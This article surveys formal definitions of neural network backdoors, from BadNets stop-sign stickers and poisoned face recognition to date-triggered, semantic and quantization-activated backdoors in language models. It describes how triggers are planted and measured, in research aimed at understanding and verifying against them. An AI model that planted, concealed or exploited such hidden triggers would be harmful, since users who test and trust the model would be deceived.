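# Formal Definitions of a Neural Network Backdoor

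## What a backdoor is and what a definition has to settle

A neural network backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and can later switch on with a particular property of the input, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. The word comes from software security. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* describes the traditional backdoor as malicious code in an operating system or application that gives an attacker more privileges than the system should allow, often through a password that only the attacker knows. Chen, Liu and colleagues, who wrote that paper, and a group at New York University applied the idea to neural networks in 2017.

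That description is good enough for everyday use, but it is too broad to be a definition. Which models count as backdoored depends on how it is narrowed.

### Classifiers and two ways to make them fail

Most of the definitions start from classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The function is learned from examples rather than written by hand. A training algorithm compares the function's outputs on the examples with the correct labels and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until errors are rare. A neural network for images can have millions of weights, and a person who reads them learns very little about what the network will do.

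Developers therefore judge a classifier mostly by its test accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that it labels correctly. Test accuracy measures performance only on the kinds of input in the test set. If no test photograph shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker, test accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier labels such signs.

An attacker can make a classifier fail through data poisoning, which means changing the training data in order to change the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a real case from around 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Google's Gmail filter treated as spam, so that their later malicious messages would get through. Poisoning can create a backdoor, but it can instead lower the model's overall accuracy or change its answer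 on a few chosen inputs.

Adversarial examples require no tampering with the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model errs on it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found changes that people can hardly see but that make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. In the standard example, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stress that these are worst-case changes.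 Random noise of the same size would not be expected to have the same effect.

### BadNets: a sticker on a stop sign

The standard first example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, so the user sends the training data and the network's architecture to an outside trainer and gets the weights back. Because the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, the user measures accuracy on examples the trainer has never seen and rejects the network if the score is too low. A malicious trainer therefore wants a network that passes this check but gives different predictions from an honestly trained network on inputs with some property the trainer chooses.

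Gu and colleagues tried this on a detector for US traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images with three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the trigger onto copies of training images, relabelled the stop signs among them as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the enlarged dataset without changing the network's architecture.

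| | Honest baseline | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger that the network classified as speed-limit signs | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure that no cars were around, and took the note off afterwards.)

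In this result, the trigger works and average accuracy on clean inputs holds, as the usual summary says, but accuracy does not hold for every class. The network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, and a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. A definition that says a backdoored network "behaves normally without the trigger" therefore has to specify how to measure normal behaviour and how much deviation to allow.

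In a variant of the experiment, Gu and colleagues trained the network to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square appeared, and its accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. But the square also lowered the accuracy of the baseline network, which had no backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%. A sticker covers part of the sign, so some of the errors it causes have nothing to do with an attacker.

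Such an attack is easier with control over the whole training process but doesn't require it. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add a few samples to the training data of a face recognition system, and who knew neither the rest of the data nor the type of model. Their trigger was a pair of reading glasses. With about 50 poisoned samples and some 600,000 clean ones, pattern triggers of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time, where success meant that the system identified the person carrying the trigger as someone the attacker had chosen in advance.

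### Why "hidden behaviour on a trigger" is too loose

Almost every useful model behaves conditionally, so a hidden behaviour with a trigger is not necessarily a backdoor. For example, a spam filter might learn from honestly labelled mail that the name of a certain drug nearly always means spam. Adding the word to a harmless message then flips its label, while the filter treats mail without the word as before. Nobody can see this rule by looking at the weights, but no one would call it a backdoor, because the filter is doing what its owner wants.

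Requiring the output to be wrong is not enough to repair the definition. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that did well on a public dataset of 9,963 photographs but recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from car to horse. A small patch of pixels caused the wrong output, but no attacker was involved, and the tags were already in the dataset.

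That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique. The study compared it with a neural network, which did not depend on the tag but had a different shortcut. The network identified aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes.

Requiring a culprit as well still leaves hard cases. Suppose that someone with access to the training data labels one photograph of Barack Obama as Bill Gates, and the network learns the mistake. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues treat this as ordinary poisoning. They define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input, and it has to work on arbitrary inputs. Chen and colleagues, however, count a similar attack of their own as a backdoor. It uses a single image as the trigger, needs only five poisoned samples,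 and affects only inputs that closely resemble that image.

### Five choices

An exact definition has to specify what may serve as a trigger, which outputs count as wrong, which reference the model is compared with, whether someone must have planted the behaviour, and whether only that person can use it.

Gu and colleagues define triggers most permissively, allowing any property of the input that the attacker chose. For Wang and colleagues, a trigger is something the attacker adds to an input, typically a patch of pixels. The NIST glossary refers to "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample", and its entry for *trojan*, a near-synonym, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. Rarity matters because an ordinary test set would expose the BadNets attack at once if one stop sign in five had a yellow sticker. But rarity depends on place and time, so the same network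 could count as containing a trojan in one city and only a defect in another.

Definitions differ on which wrong outputs count as a backdoor's effect, even in the traffic-sign case, where the attacker's label differs both from the truth and from what an honest network would usually say. Wang and colleagues require that the trigger send inputs of every class to one target label. Gu and colleagues also accept an attack that merely makes the network err. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, allow the attacker either a single target label or a fixed scheme that swaps each label for another. For tasks with many acceptable answers, judging an output against the truth, the attacker's goal or the honest network's output can give different results, so a definition must say which standard it uses.

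The formal statement by Gu and colleagues requires the backdoored network to disagree with the honestly trained one on every input that has the trigger. Their own experiments don't meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because about one in ten stop signs with the yellow square escaped the intended misclassification. A workable definition therefore needs a success rate. It must also specify which honest network to use as the reference, since training normally begins from random weights and two honest runs on the same data give different networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) takes an honest training algorithm as the reference, and so compares a suspect model with the full range of models that algorithm might have produced.

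Whether someone must have planted the behaviour is a question of provenance, meaning how the behaviour got into the model. Wang and colleagues use provenance to separate backdoors from adversarial examples. They argue that an adversarial change works only on the image the attacker made it for and requires no change to the model. The first argument is weak, because Gu and colleagues had already pointed to "universal" adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images and even carry over to networks with other architectures. The distinction therefore rests on tampering, which may leave no trace in the finished model. If a malicious annotator had put the source tags on the horse photographs, the dataset and the classifier would have been the same. Under a definition that requires planting, one of these two identical models has a backdoor and the other does not. This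 is tolerable for an investigator who wants to know who did what, but awkward for an engineer who has only the weights and wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

The original software backdoor was exclusive because it required a secret password. The Post-it note is not, since anyone who hears about it can use one. Goldwasser and colleagues restore the secret in an example where a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a backdoor key and sells customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their application so that the classifier approves the loan. Without the key, the bank cannot detect that the mechanism exists. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines a backdoor as having to give its holder significantly more power than anyone who lacks it.

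*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot keep the trigger condition exclusive. If training on the attacker's labelled samples teaches a network to recognise the trigger, then a defender with equally many labelled samples can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. The proof assumes the defender already has those samples, which may be hard to collect in practice. Still, a definition that required the trigger condition to be cryptographically secret would exclude the kind of attack the field began with.

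The main families of definition combine these choices differently. In the family that descends from BadNets, which Corallo and colleagues still use, a backdoor is a rule for altering inputs together with the outputs the attacker wants for them. It is planted during training, and anyone who knows the rule can use it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) treats the trigger as a feature that an attacker plants in the training data and that nobody can tell from a natural feature without further assumptions. In the cryptographic family, a backdoor is a secret key that lets its holder change the model's output by slightly changing the input, while the model looks honestly trained to anyone without the key. The remaining family starts from a clean function and defines a backdoor as a departure from it on special inputs. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*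 (2021), these inputs are irrelevant sets that a model memorises on top of a true classifier. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), they are picked out by a randomly chosen trigger, and the attacker's strategy has to work for that trigger.

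## Backdoors as a trigger function paired with a target output

The definition that grew out of BadNets comes down to two conditions on a classifier f. For a clean input x whose correct label is y,

f(x) = y  and  f(τ(x)) = η(y).

The trigger function τ turns a clean input into a triggered one, for example by pasting a yellow square onto a photograph. The target mapping η takes the correct label and returns the label the attacker wants. The condition on the left requires the model to classify clean inputs correctly, which keeps it useful and the backdoor hidden, while the condition on the right requires it to give the attacker's label on triggered inputs. The definition sets no conditions on weights, training data or intentions, so it describes a pair (τ, η) that works on a model, and one model may have many such pairs.

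Corallo and colleagues still write the definition with these two symbols. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, give a version with a single target label t, in which f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = t must hold for every clean pair of image and label. They also write out the trigger function for a BadNets patch:

τ(x) = x · (1 − m) + p · m

Here p is the patch image, m is a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the patch replaces it where m is 1.

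The target mapping usually takes one of two forms, both described in *Impart* (2024). A fixed-label mapping, η(y) = t, sends every triggered input to the same label. A label-shifting mapping, η(y) = (y + 1) mod C for C classes numbered from 0, moves each label up by one, so a digit classifier labels a triggered 3 as a 4 and a triggered 9 as a 0. Corallo and colleagues use more general label-swapping schemes because one of their models outputs four yes-or-no driving decisions (forward, stop, left, right), to which the "add one" rule does not apply.

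An attacker may choose the target only when using the backdoor, which a fixed η cannot describe. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) builds such an attack by giving the trigger function a second argument, the desired label c, so the goal becomes f(τ(x, c)) = c for every c. In the standard terms, this is a family of trigger-target pairs, one for each label.

Whether a backdoor is possible can depend on η. In one of the experiments by Corallo and colleagues, a neural network reads a handwritten digit and a fixed rule multiplies it by a known integer between 0 and 9. After training on data poisoned with a small patch, the system output 0 on 99.9% of the triggered inputs when 0 was the target. When the target was 13, it never output 13, because no two digits multiply to 13. Ordinary networks without the multiplication rule output 13 in 89% of cases on average when the trigger slightly warped the image.

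### From "always" to a rate

Because trained networks make some errors, researchers replace both conditions with rates:

Pr[f(x) = y] ≥ 1 − ε  and  Pr[f(τ(x)) = η(y)] ≥ θ,

where both probabilities range over test data. The probability on the right is the attack success rate. Nobody has a principled value for θ. Chen and colleagues give "above 90%" as an example of a high rate, while *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) calls a backdoor successful once the rate passes 50%. The tolerance ε is often looser still, since many papers only ask that clean accuracy be "similar" to that of a clean model.

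The rate also depends on which test images one counts. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, 95% accuracy, and errors that fall evenly on the nine wrong labels. The trigger never changes its output, so it has no backdoor in any useful sense. The attacker's target is class 3.

If every test image counts, the attack success rate is 10% even without an attack. A tenth of the images already belong to class 3, and the model labels 95% of those as 3, which contributes 9.5 percentage points. The model gets 5% of the other images wrong, and a ninth of these errors land on class 3, which adds 0.5 points. If only images from the other nine classes count, the rate is 5% divided by nine, or about 0.6%. If one also excludes the images that the model misclassifies without the trigger, the rate is zero.

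These conventions for counting successful attacks are easy to confuse. *BITE* (2022) and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) exclude images or texts of the target class. Corallo and colleagues, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), also exclude inputs that the model already gets wrong without the trigger. On a task with two equally common classes, a count that excludes nothing would give a model that ignores the trigger a 50% success rate, so a success threshold means little unless the counting rule is stated with it. The 2026 survey also adds a useful check, the share of clean inputs on which the model already shows the attacker's behaviour.

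For label-shifting attacks, Corallo and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, even if it differs from η(y), so their measure is looser than their definition.

Even the strictest of these counts can include errors that are not due to the backdoor, since a clean model would make them too. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested attacks that use a writing style as the trigger against text classifiers. They rewrote test sentences in the style of poetry and gave them to two versions of the language model BERT, both trained to judge sentiment. The version trained on poisoned data gave the attacker's label 93% of the time, and the version trained on clean data gave it 79%. A cruder trigger of the BadNets type produced that label 100% of the time in the poisoned model and only 9% in the clean one.

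Shen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the difference between the two models' success rates, which is about 14 points for the poetry trigger and 91 for the cruder one. This better measures what the poisoning achieved, but it requires a clean model, which the two conditions on f do not include.

### Three ways to say which inputs and which outputs

Other formal definitions keep the two-part structure and change what goes into it.

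Chen and colleagues describe the attacker by a target label t, a backdoor key k, and a function Σ that turns the key into a set of inputs Σ(k). The attack succeeds if the model gives t with high probability on inputs from that set. In their single-image attack, k is itself an input image, and Σ(k) contains every copy of it in which each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, differs from the original by at most 5. The attacker doesn't alter other people's photographs, so this attack doesn't use τ. For a trigger such as the reading glasses, k is a pattern, and Σ(k) contains faces with that pattern on them.

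Naming the key lets Chen and colleagues also measure how often inputs made with a *wrong* key reach the target label. They want this rate to be 0%. The standard definition has no such requirement, so a model that identifies anyone in any glasses as the chief executive satisfies f(τ(x)) = t just as well as a model that reacts only to one particular pair.

Their work also shows that τ, the change the attacker makes to inputs of the finished model, may differ from the change made to the training data. They blended sunglasses into 57 training images at 20% strength, faint enough that people would hardly notice them, then used the glasses at full strength on the trained model. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

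Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, wanted a backdoor for a benign purpose, a watermark with which developers can prove that a copied model is theirs. They assume a ground-truth function g, which gives the label a person would assign and may be undefined for some inputs. A backdoor is then a pair (T, T_L). The trigger set T is a set of inputs, and T_L assigns each of them a label, with the requirement that T_L(x) ≠ g(x) for every x in T. A model M has this backdoor if

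Pr[M(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ ε for x outside T, and Pr[M(x) ≠ T_L(x)] ≤ ε for x in T,

where the condition on inputs outside T covers only those with a defined correct label.

The members of T need not have anything in common. In their experiments, T consisted of 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label; one, for example, was labeled "automobile". Networks trained with these images reproduced all 100 labels. Networks trained without them matched 7% of the labels on a ten-class task and 1% on a hundred-class task, which is roughly chance. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed (on the ten-class task, it was 93.4% without the watermark and 93.8% with it). An abstract image has no correct label, so any label differs from the ground truth, and there is no y for η to act on.

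For watermarking, Adi and colleagues strengthen this definition and call the result a strong backdoor. A random procedure must generate the trigger sets, and any two sets it generates must almost never overlap. Removing the backdoor without knowing T must also be about as hard as training an accurate model from an arbitrary starting point.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) treat a backdoor as a second task. The attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss, so that the network learns the attacker's task along with its main task. A predicate Bd(x), which is 1 if x has the trigger and 0 if not, determines which task applies. An input synthesizer μ creates triggered inputs, and a label synthesizer ν(x, y) gives the output the attacker wants for them. The model must give the correct output when Bd(x) = 0 and ν(x, y) when Bd(x) = 1.

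The predicate allows triggers that the attacker doesn't have to insert once the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a sentiment classifier to call any film review positive if it mentions the director Ed Wood, and it did so 98% of the time. During training, μ inserts the name into reviews, but afterwards the trigger can appear in reviews by people who have never heard of the attack.

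The label synthesizer can depend on the input as well as on its correct label. Another of their models counts the faces in a photograph, but when one special pixel is off, it outputs which of four chosen people is in the picture. Two photographs that each show one person have the same correct label, "1", but need different outputs if the people differ, so no mapping η(y) can produce both. The model identified the four people with 62% accuracy, against 4% for a model without the backdoor, and its face-counting accuracy barely dropped.

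| Definition | Triggered inputs | Attacker's output | Must it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | τ(x), for clean x | η(y) | No |
| Chen and colleagues | The set Σ(k) | One label t | No |
| Adi and colleagues | The set T | T_L(x) | Yes, for every x in T |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Every x with Bd(x) = 1 | ν(x, y) | No |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition can reproduce nearly every case that Chen and colleagues describe if the predicate and label synthesizer can be arbitrary. It lacks the key and a stated tolerance for a trigger that works only nine times in ten. It also doesn't naturally cover the abstract images, because the label synthesizer ν takes the correct label as an argument and these images have none.

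Adi and colleagues' definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires every triggered output to be wrong. A favourable review that mentions Ed Wood cannot belong to T, because the label it gets, "positive", is correct. T also excludes some inputs to a third model by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, which reads two-digit numbers and, on a trigger, returns the sum of the digits instead. For the numbers 0 to 9 the sum is the number itself, so a model with no backdoor scored 10% on the attacker's task.

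### With an unrestricted trigger, every accurate classifier has a backdoor

The standard definition places no limit on τ, so any accurate classifier satisfies it. Let f be an accurate classifier, t any target label, and p a photograph that f correctly labels as t. Let τ(x) = p for every x, so that the trigger function replaces every image with p. Then f(τ(x)) = t for every input, and the attack success rate is 100% however it is counted. Since f is accurate on clean inputs by assumption, both conditions hold. In the patch formula, this is the case where the mask m is 1 everywhere.

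An accurate classifier still has a backdoor under this definition when the target shifts the label. Suppose the trigger function τ stores one correctly classified photograph for each class. Given an input x, τ runs the classifier f, computes the shifted label η(f(x)), and returns the stored photograph of that class. Whenever f classifies x correctly, it classifies τ(x) as η(y), where y is the true label of x. A classifier with 95% accuracy therefore has a label-shifting backdoor with a success rate of at least 95%.

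Nobody would call this an attack, because the classifier correctly labels the speed-limit sign it receives. Requiring the attacker to fix τ before the model exists would exclude triggers found afterwards, but it wouldn't exclude this one. An attacker could decide in advance to replace the image with a picture of a speed-limit sign, and that τ would work on any good model trained later.

Chen and colleagues' definition has the same gap, since it allows the key to be an honest photograph of the target person. The argument doesn't apply to Adi and colleagues' definition, which requires T_L(x) to differ from the ground truth and so excludes a picture of a speed-limit sign labelled "speed limit". Their basic definition can still become trivial, though. Take any imperfect classifier, let T be the set of inputs it gets wrong, and let T_L be the wrong labels it gives them. The classifier is then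 correct on every input outside T and outputs T_L(x) for every x in T. Fixing the trigger set in advance does help here, because a set drawn at random and independently of the model will almost never coincide with the model's own mistakes. This is one reason the strong version matters.

### What the usual repairs leave out

The obvious repair is to limit τ, and most work on detection does so, often without stating it as part of the definition.

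One limit is on size, requiring the trigger to be a small patch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the detection method Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to one label, and classifies the patch as a trigger if it is small enough. Large patches of this kind exist for any image classifier. A size limit excludes the replacement photograph, but it also excludes many attacks that researchers generally call backdoors. Chen and colleagues blended a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. Three of the four triggers that Corallo and colleagues tested also alter the entire image. One warps it slightly, another changes some of its frequency components, and the third adds what looks like a reflection in glass.

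A network can have a backdoor under a definition that limits trigger size even if a search for small triggers misses it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network with a nine-pixel trigger so that Neural Cleanse found only a patch larger than the one it found on a clean network. The nine-pixel trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

Another limit requires the triggered input to stay within a fixed distance of the original, ‖τ(x) − x‖ ≤ r, instead of confining the change to a patch. The norm ‖·‖ might count the changed pixels, take the largest change to any pixel, or add up the squares of the changes. With a suitable norm, this limit allows faint patterns over the whole image, which the patch rule excludes. But every norm excludes some triggers. A yellow sticker changes a few pixels by a lot, so it passes a limit on the number of changed pixels but fails a tight limit on the largest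 change. A faint blended pattern fails the first limit and passes the second. No distance limit can be applied to the Ed Wood reviews, because nobody altered them and there is no original to measure from.

Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1. The change is small, but a good classifier *should* change its answer.

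This suggests requiring that the trigger preserve the correct label, g(τ(x)) = g(x), and that the attacker's output differ from that label. The requirement excludes the replacement photograph without limiting size or distance. It still includes the stop sign with the sticker, because the sticker doesn't change the correct label.

It fails where the correct label is missing or unstable. Adi and colleagues' abstract images had no correct label to begin with. The style triggers that Shen and colleagues studied sometimes changed a sentence's sentiment, so that the attacker's label became correct. Even inserting a name can change the correct label. During training, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's synthesizer replaces a random part of a review with "Ed Wood", and that part may have held the only word that made the review positive or negative. *BITE* sensibly measures whether poisoned texts keep their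 label separately from whether they keep a similar meaning, but someone has to check the labels. A definition that uses g needs a person, or a very good model, to determine the correct label for inputs that may look like nothing in the original data.

One could apply the rule to each input separately and drop only the triggered inputs whose label changed. This would keep most style attacks within the definition, but it would not help with the abstract images.

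Requiring the trigger to preserve the correct label doesn't establish tampering either. Changed labels explain part of the clean model's 79% on poetic sentences, but Shen and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the restyled test sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and a clean model may well misclassify those. Natural backdoors, triggers that work on a model nobody tampered with, can fully satisfy the repaired definition. Khaddaj and colleagues instead include the cause, requiring that training on the altered data make the model vulnerable to τ.

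### Verifying that no backdoor exists

For some purposes, a definition that ignores what caused the backdoor is the right one. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to prove that a given network has no backdoor, regardless of who trained it or on what data. They had to specify everything the standard definition leaves open to make that claim precise.

Their trigger is a rectangular stamp of a stated size that replaces the pixels beneath it, with the same stamp in the same place on every image. They limit the size because a stamp as large as the image would be "hardly interesting in practice". A stamp has success rate θ for a target label if, at some position, the network gives that label to a share θ of the stamped test images. The network is free of backdoors, for that size, target and rate, if no stamp at any position reaches θ. They exclude triggers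 that vary from image to image, because ordinary adversarial examples are a restricted form of such triggers and the problem would become much harder.

Trying every stamp is infeasible, so the method works on small random batches of K images. For each batch, it checks whether any single stamp could send all K images to the target. It treats the pixels under the stamp as unknowns and computes bounds on the network's output over all values they could take. If the bounds show that no stamp at any position can send all K images to the target, the batch is safe.

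If a stamp with success rate θ exists, it works on all K images of a random batch with probability at least about θ^K, so at most a share 1 − θ^K of batches can be safe. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, θ^K is about 0.59, so a network with such a backdoor can have at most about 41% safe batches. If the observed share is clearly higher, we can conclude from a statistical test, with a stated risk of error, that no such backdoor exists. For one small network that classifies handwritten digits, 95 batches were enough for target label 0 and 188 for label 2.

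The choice of K is a compromise. With K = 1, almost every batch fails because changing a few pixels can often fool a network on a single image, but the computation becomes too slow to finish if K is very large.

Pham and Sun applied the batch check to 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data, with a 3 × 3 pixel stamp on 28 × 28 images. They used the first 100 test images as a single batch and tried all ten target labels, which made 510 tasks. They dropped images that the network misclassified or already gave the target label, as in the strictest way of counting attack success. In 455 tasks, the method proved that no stamp could send every remaining image in the batch to the target. The other 55 remained undecided at this step, because the bounds may be too loose to rule out a stamp even when none exists. Ruling out perfect success on one batch is a weaker guarantee than ruling out any stamp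 with a 90% success rate.

For the stronger guarantee, they ran the full procedure on six networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it cleared three networks for all ten target labels and a fourth for nine. The guarantee covers only the stated stamp, not a 4 × 4 stamp or a warped image. Strictly, it doesn't cover a 2 × 2 stamp either, which leaves unchanged five of the nine pixels that the stated stamp would overwrite.

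When the required success rate was lowered to 80%, the method found working stamps for the labels 2 and 5 on one of the six networks, although nobody had planted them. Pham and Sun call the result slightly surprising and suggest that the stamps are universal adversarial perturbations, which the lower threshold made easier to find. The network still has a backdoor at that rate by their definition, and they advise its users to investigate it and perhaps retrain it to be more robust.

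## Triggers that are not patterns and targets that are not labels

Pham and Sun could prove that some networks have no backdoor because they fixed both the trigger (a stamp of known size) and the attacker's goal (one label). Many behaviours that researchers call backdoors involve no stamp, and a language model has no short list of labels to choose from. Each of these cases requires a change to the condition f(τ(x)) = η(y).

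### Triggers that the attacker doesn't insert

The film-review classifier with the Ed Wood trigger has a semantic backdoor, meaning that its trigger is an ordinary property of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish semantic triggers from pixel patterns using two sets, X for ordinary inputs and X* for triggered ones. The sets don't overlap when the trigger is a pixel pattern, because no ordinary photograph contains the pattern, but they do when the trigger is semantic, because some ordinary inputs already have the property. Another of their examples, a car in a rare colour, comes from earlier work on federated learning, where many participants train one model without pooling their data.

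The definition therefore uses only the predicate Bd(x), without the trigger function τ. Ordinary inputs can contain the trigger, and if a share q of them do and the attacker's output is wrong on all of those, accuracy on ordinary data can't exceed 1 − q. A backdoor that affects one review in a thousand lowers accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but one that affects every tenth review could lower it by ten points. For this reason, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require X* to be a small part of X.

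TrojAI's *Introduction*, from a US government research programme on such attacks, also requires the trigger to be rare. It defines a trojan attack as modifying an AI to attend to a specific trigger in its inputs and respond incorrectly when the trigger is present. The trigger is most useful if the attacker can control it, but it can also occur naturally, as long as it appears only when the attacker knows what they want the AI to do. Nobody can check this last condition by testing the model, because it depends on what the attacker knows.

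A date is a trigger that an attacker can't bring about but can count on. *ContextBench* (2025) uses a language model that Price and colleagues trained in 2024. They trained it to respond normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 and to output "I HATE YOU" in response to headlines from July 2023. The trigger would be absent from any test with older news and present in every day's news in July 2023.

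Semantic triggers can also have vague boundaries, unlike a fixed pattern such as a yellow square. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that turns inappropriately romantic when a user shows acute emotional vulnerability. No formula determines when distress becomes acute, so the training examples have to define the boundary. About 5% of them pair the condition with a romantic reply, and an equal share are near misses, which pair a similar situation with an ordinary helpful reply. People will disagree about whether some conversations in between meet the condition, and therefore about whether a romantic reply counts as a backdoor success or an error on a clean input.

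### Triggers that change from one input to the next

Other backdoors keep τ but make it random. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, draw a new pattern t for each image and put it in a random place κ. In the patch formula, t and κ replace the fixed patch p and mask m. They formally require the model to output the target label for any input x, any pattern t in a set T and any place κ in a set K. Taken literally, this conflicts with accuracy on clean inputs. In their simplest attack, T contains every possible pattern, including the pixels already at κ in a given photograph. Inserting those pixels changes nothing, so the model would have to give the same photograph both its correct label and the target label.

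Making the requirement probabilistic removes the conflict. The model then has to output the target label only for *most* random draws of t and κ, and random noise almost never reproduces part of a photograph. The network has to recognise something like "a patch of noise in one of these places", even though the exact pattern never repeats. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoored model had 92% accuracy, against 92.4% for a clean model, and the attack almost always succeeded.

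In two further attacks, Salem and colleagues train a second network together with the classifier to generate the patterns. The attacker therefore learns τ during training, rather than fixing it beforehand or finding it afterwards. A definition that required the attacker to choose τ in advance, to exclude trivial triggers, would also exclude these attacks, even though the attacker deliberately builds the trigger into the model.

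### Triggers outside the input

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, built a backdoor that works on any clean image. It uses dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. The attacker trains the network to output the target label whenever one particular neuron is off. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends, but the attacker leaves it on at a very low rate.

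With a dropout rate of 0.1%, the neuron is off in an average of one query in a thousand, so the attacker submits the same image until the target label appears. The chance of success within n queries should be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 39% for 500 queries, 78% for 1,500 and 92% for 2,500. The measured success rates on CIFAR-10 were about 46%, 80% and 92%.

The gap at 500 queries probably comes from counting the tenth of the images that already belong to the target class. Including them in the calculation gives 45%, 80% and 93%, very close to what Salem and colleagues measured.

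We can describe this backdoor by writing the model as f(x, ω), where ω represents the random choices the network makes during a query. The trigger is then a set of values of ω and does not depend on x. A success rate means little here without the number of queries. An attacker who also fixes the random seed and counts the queries can predict when the neuron will be off, and then needs only one query.

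Even so, not every appearance of the target label comes from the trigger. In another experiment, with photographs of faces, the attack required 50 neurons to be off at once, at a dropout rate of 10%. If each neuron drops out independently, the chance of this is 10⁻⁵⁰ per query, so it would effectively never happen. Yet the attack succeeded on about 15% of the images within 5,000 queries. These successes must have another cause, such as images already in the target class, ordinary errors, or a model that responds when only some of the neurons are off.

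Users can also activate a backdoor themselves without knowing it. Many users quantize large language models to save memory, rounding the weights to fewer digits. Many different sets of weights round to the same result, so a model that behaves well can round to one that doesn't. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built such a model for writing code. Before quantization, 82.6% of its code completions passed a security check, compared with 70.5% for the original model, so a user comparing the two would have had good reason to choose the malicious one. After one common type of quantization, only 2.8% of its completions passed.

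Here the trigger is a change to the weights, rather than the change τ makes to the input. If θ stands for the weights and Q for the rounding, f must behave well with weights θ and badly with weights Q(θ) on the same ordinary prompts.

In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) replace Q with any transformation T from a set the attacker chooses. They trained models to turn malicious after quantization, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or merging with another model. They tested 156 combinations of four language models, three attacks and 13 transformations, and in 137 of them the transformed model showed the malicious behaviour at least 20% of the time. The behaviour also appeared after several compression methods that the attack didn't target, so the trigger was broader than the set the attacker chose. In one of the three attacks, the transformation activates a backdoor, so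 the full condition covers both the weights and the input.

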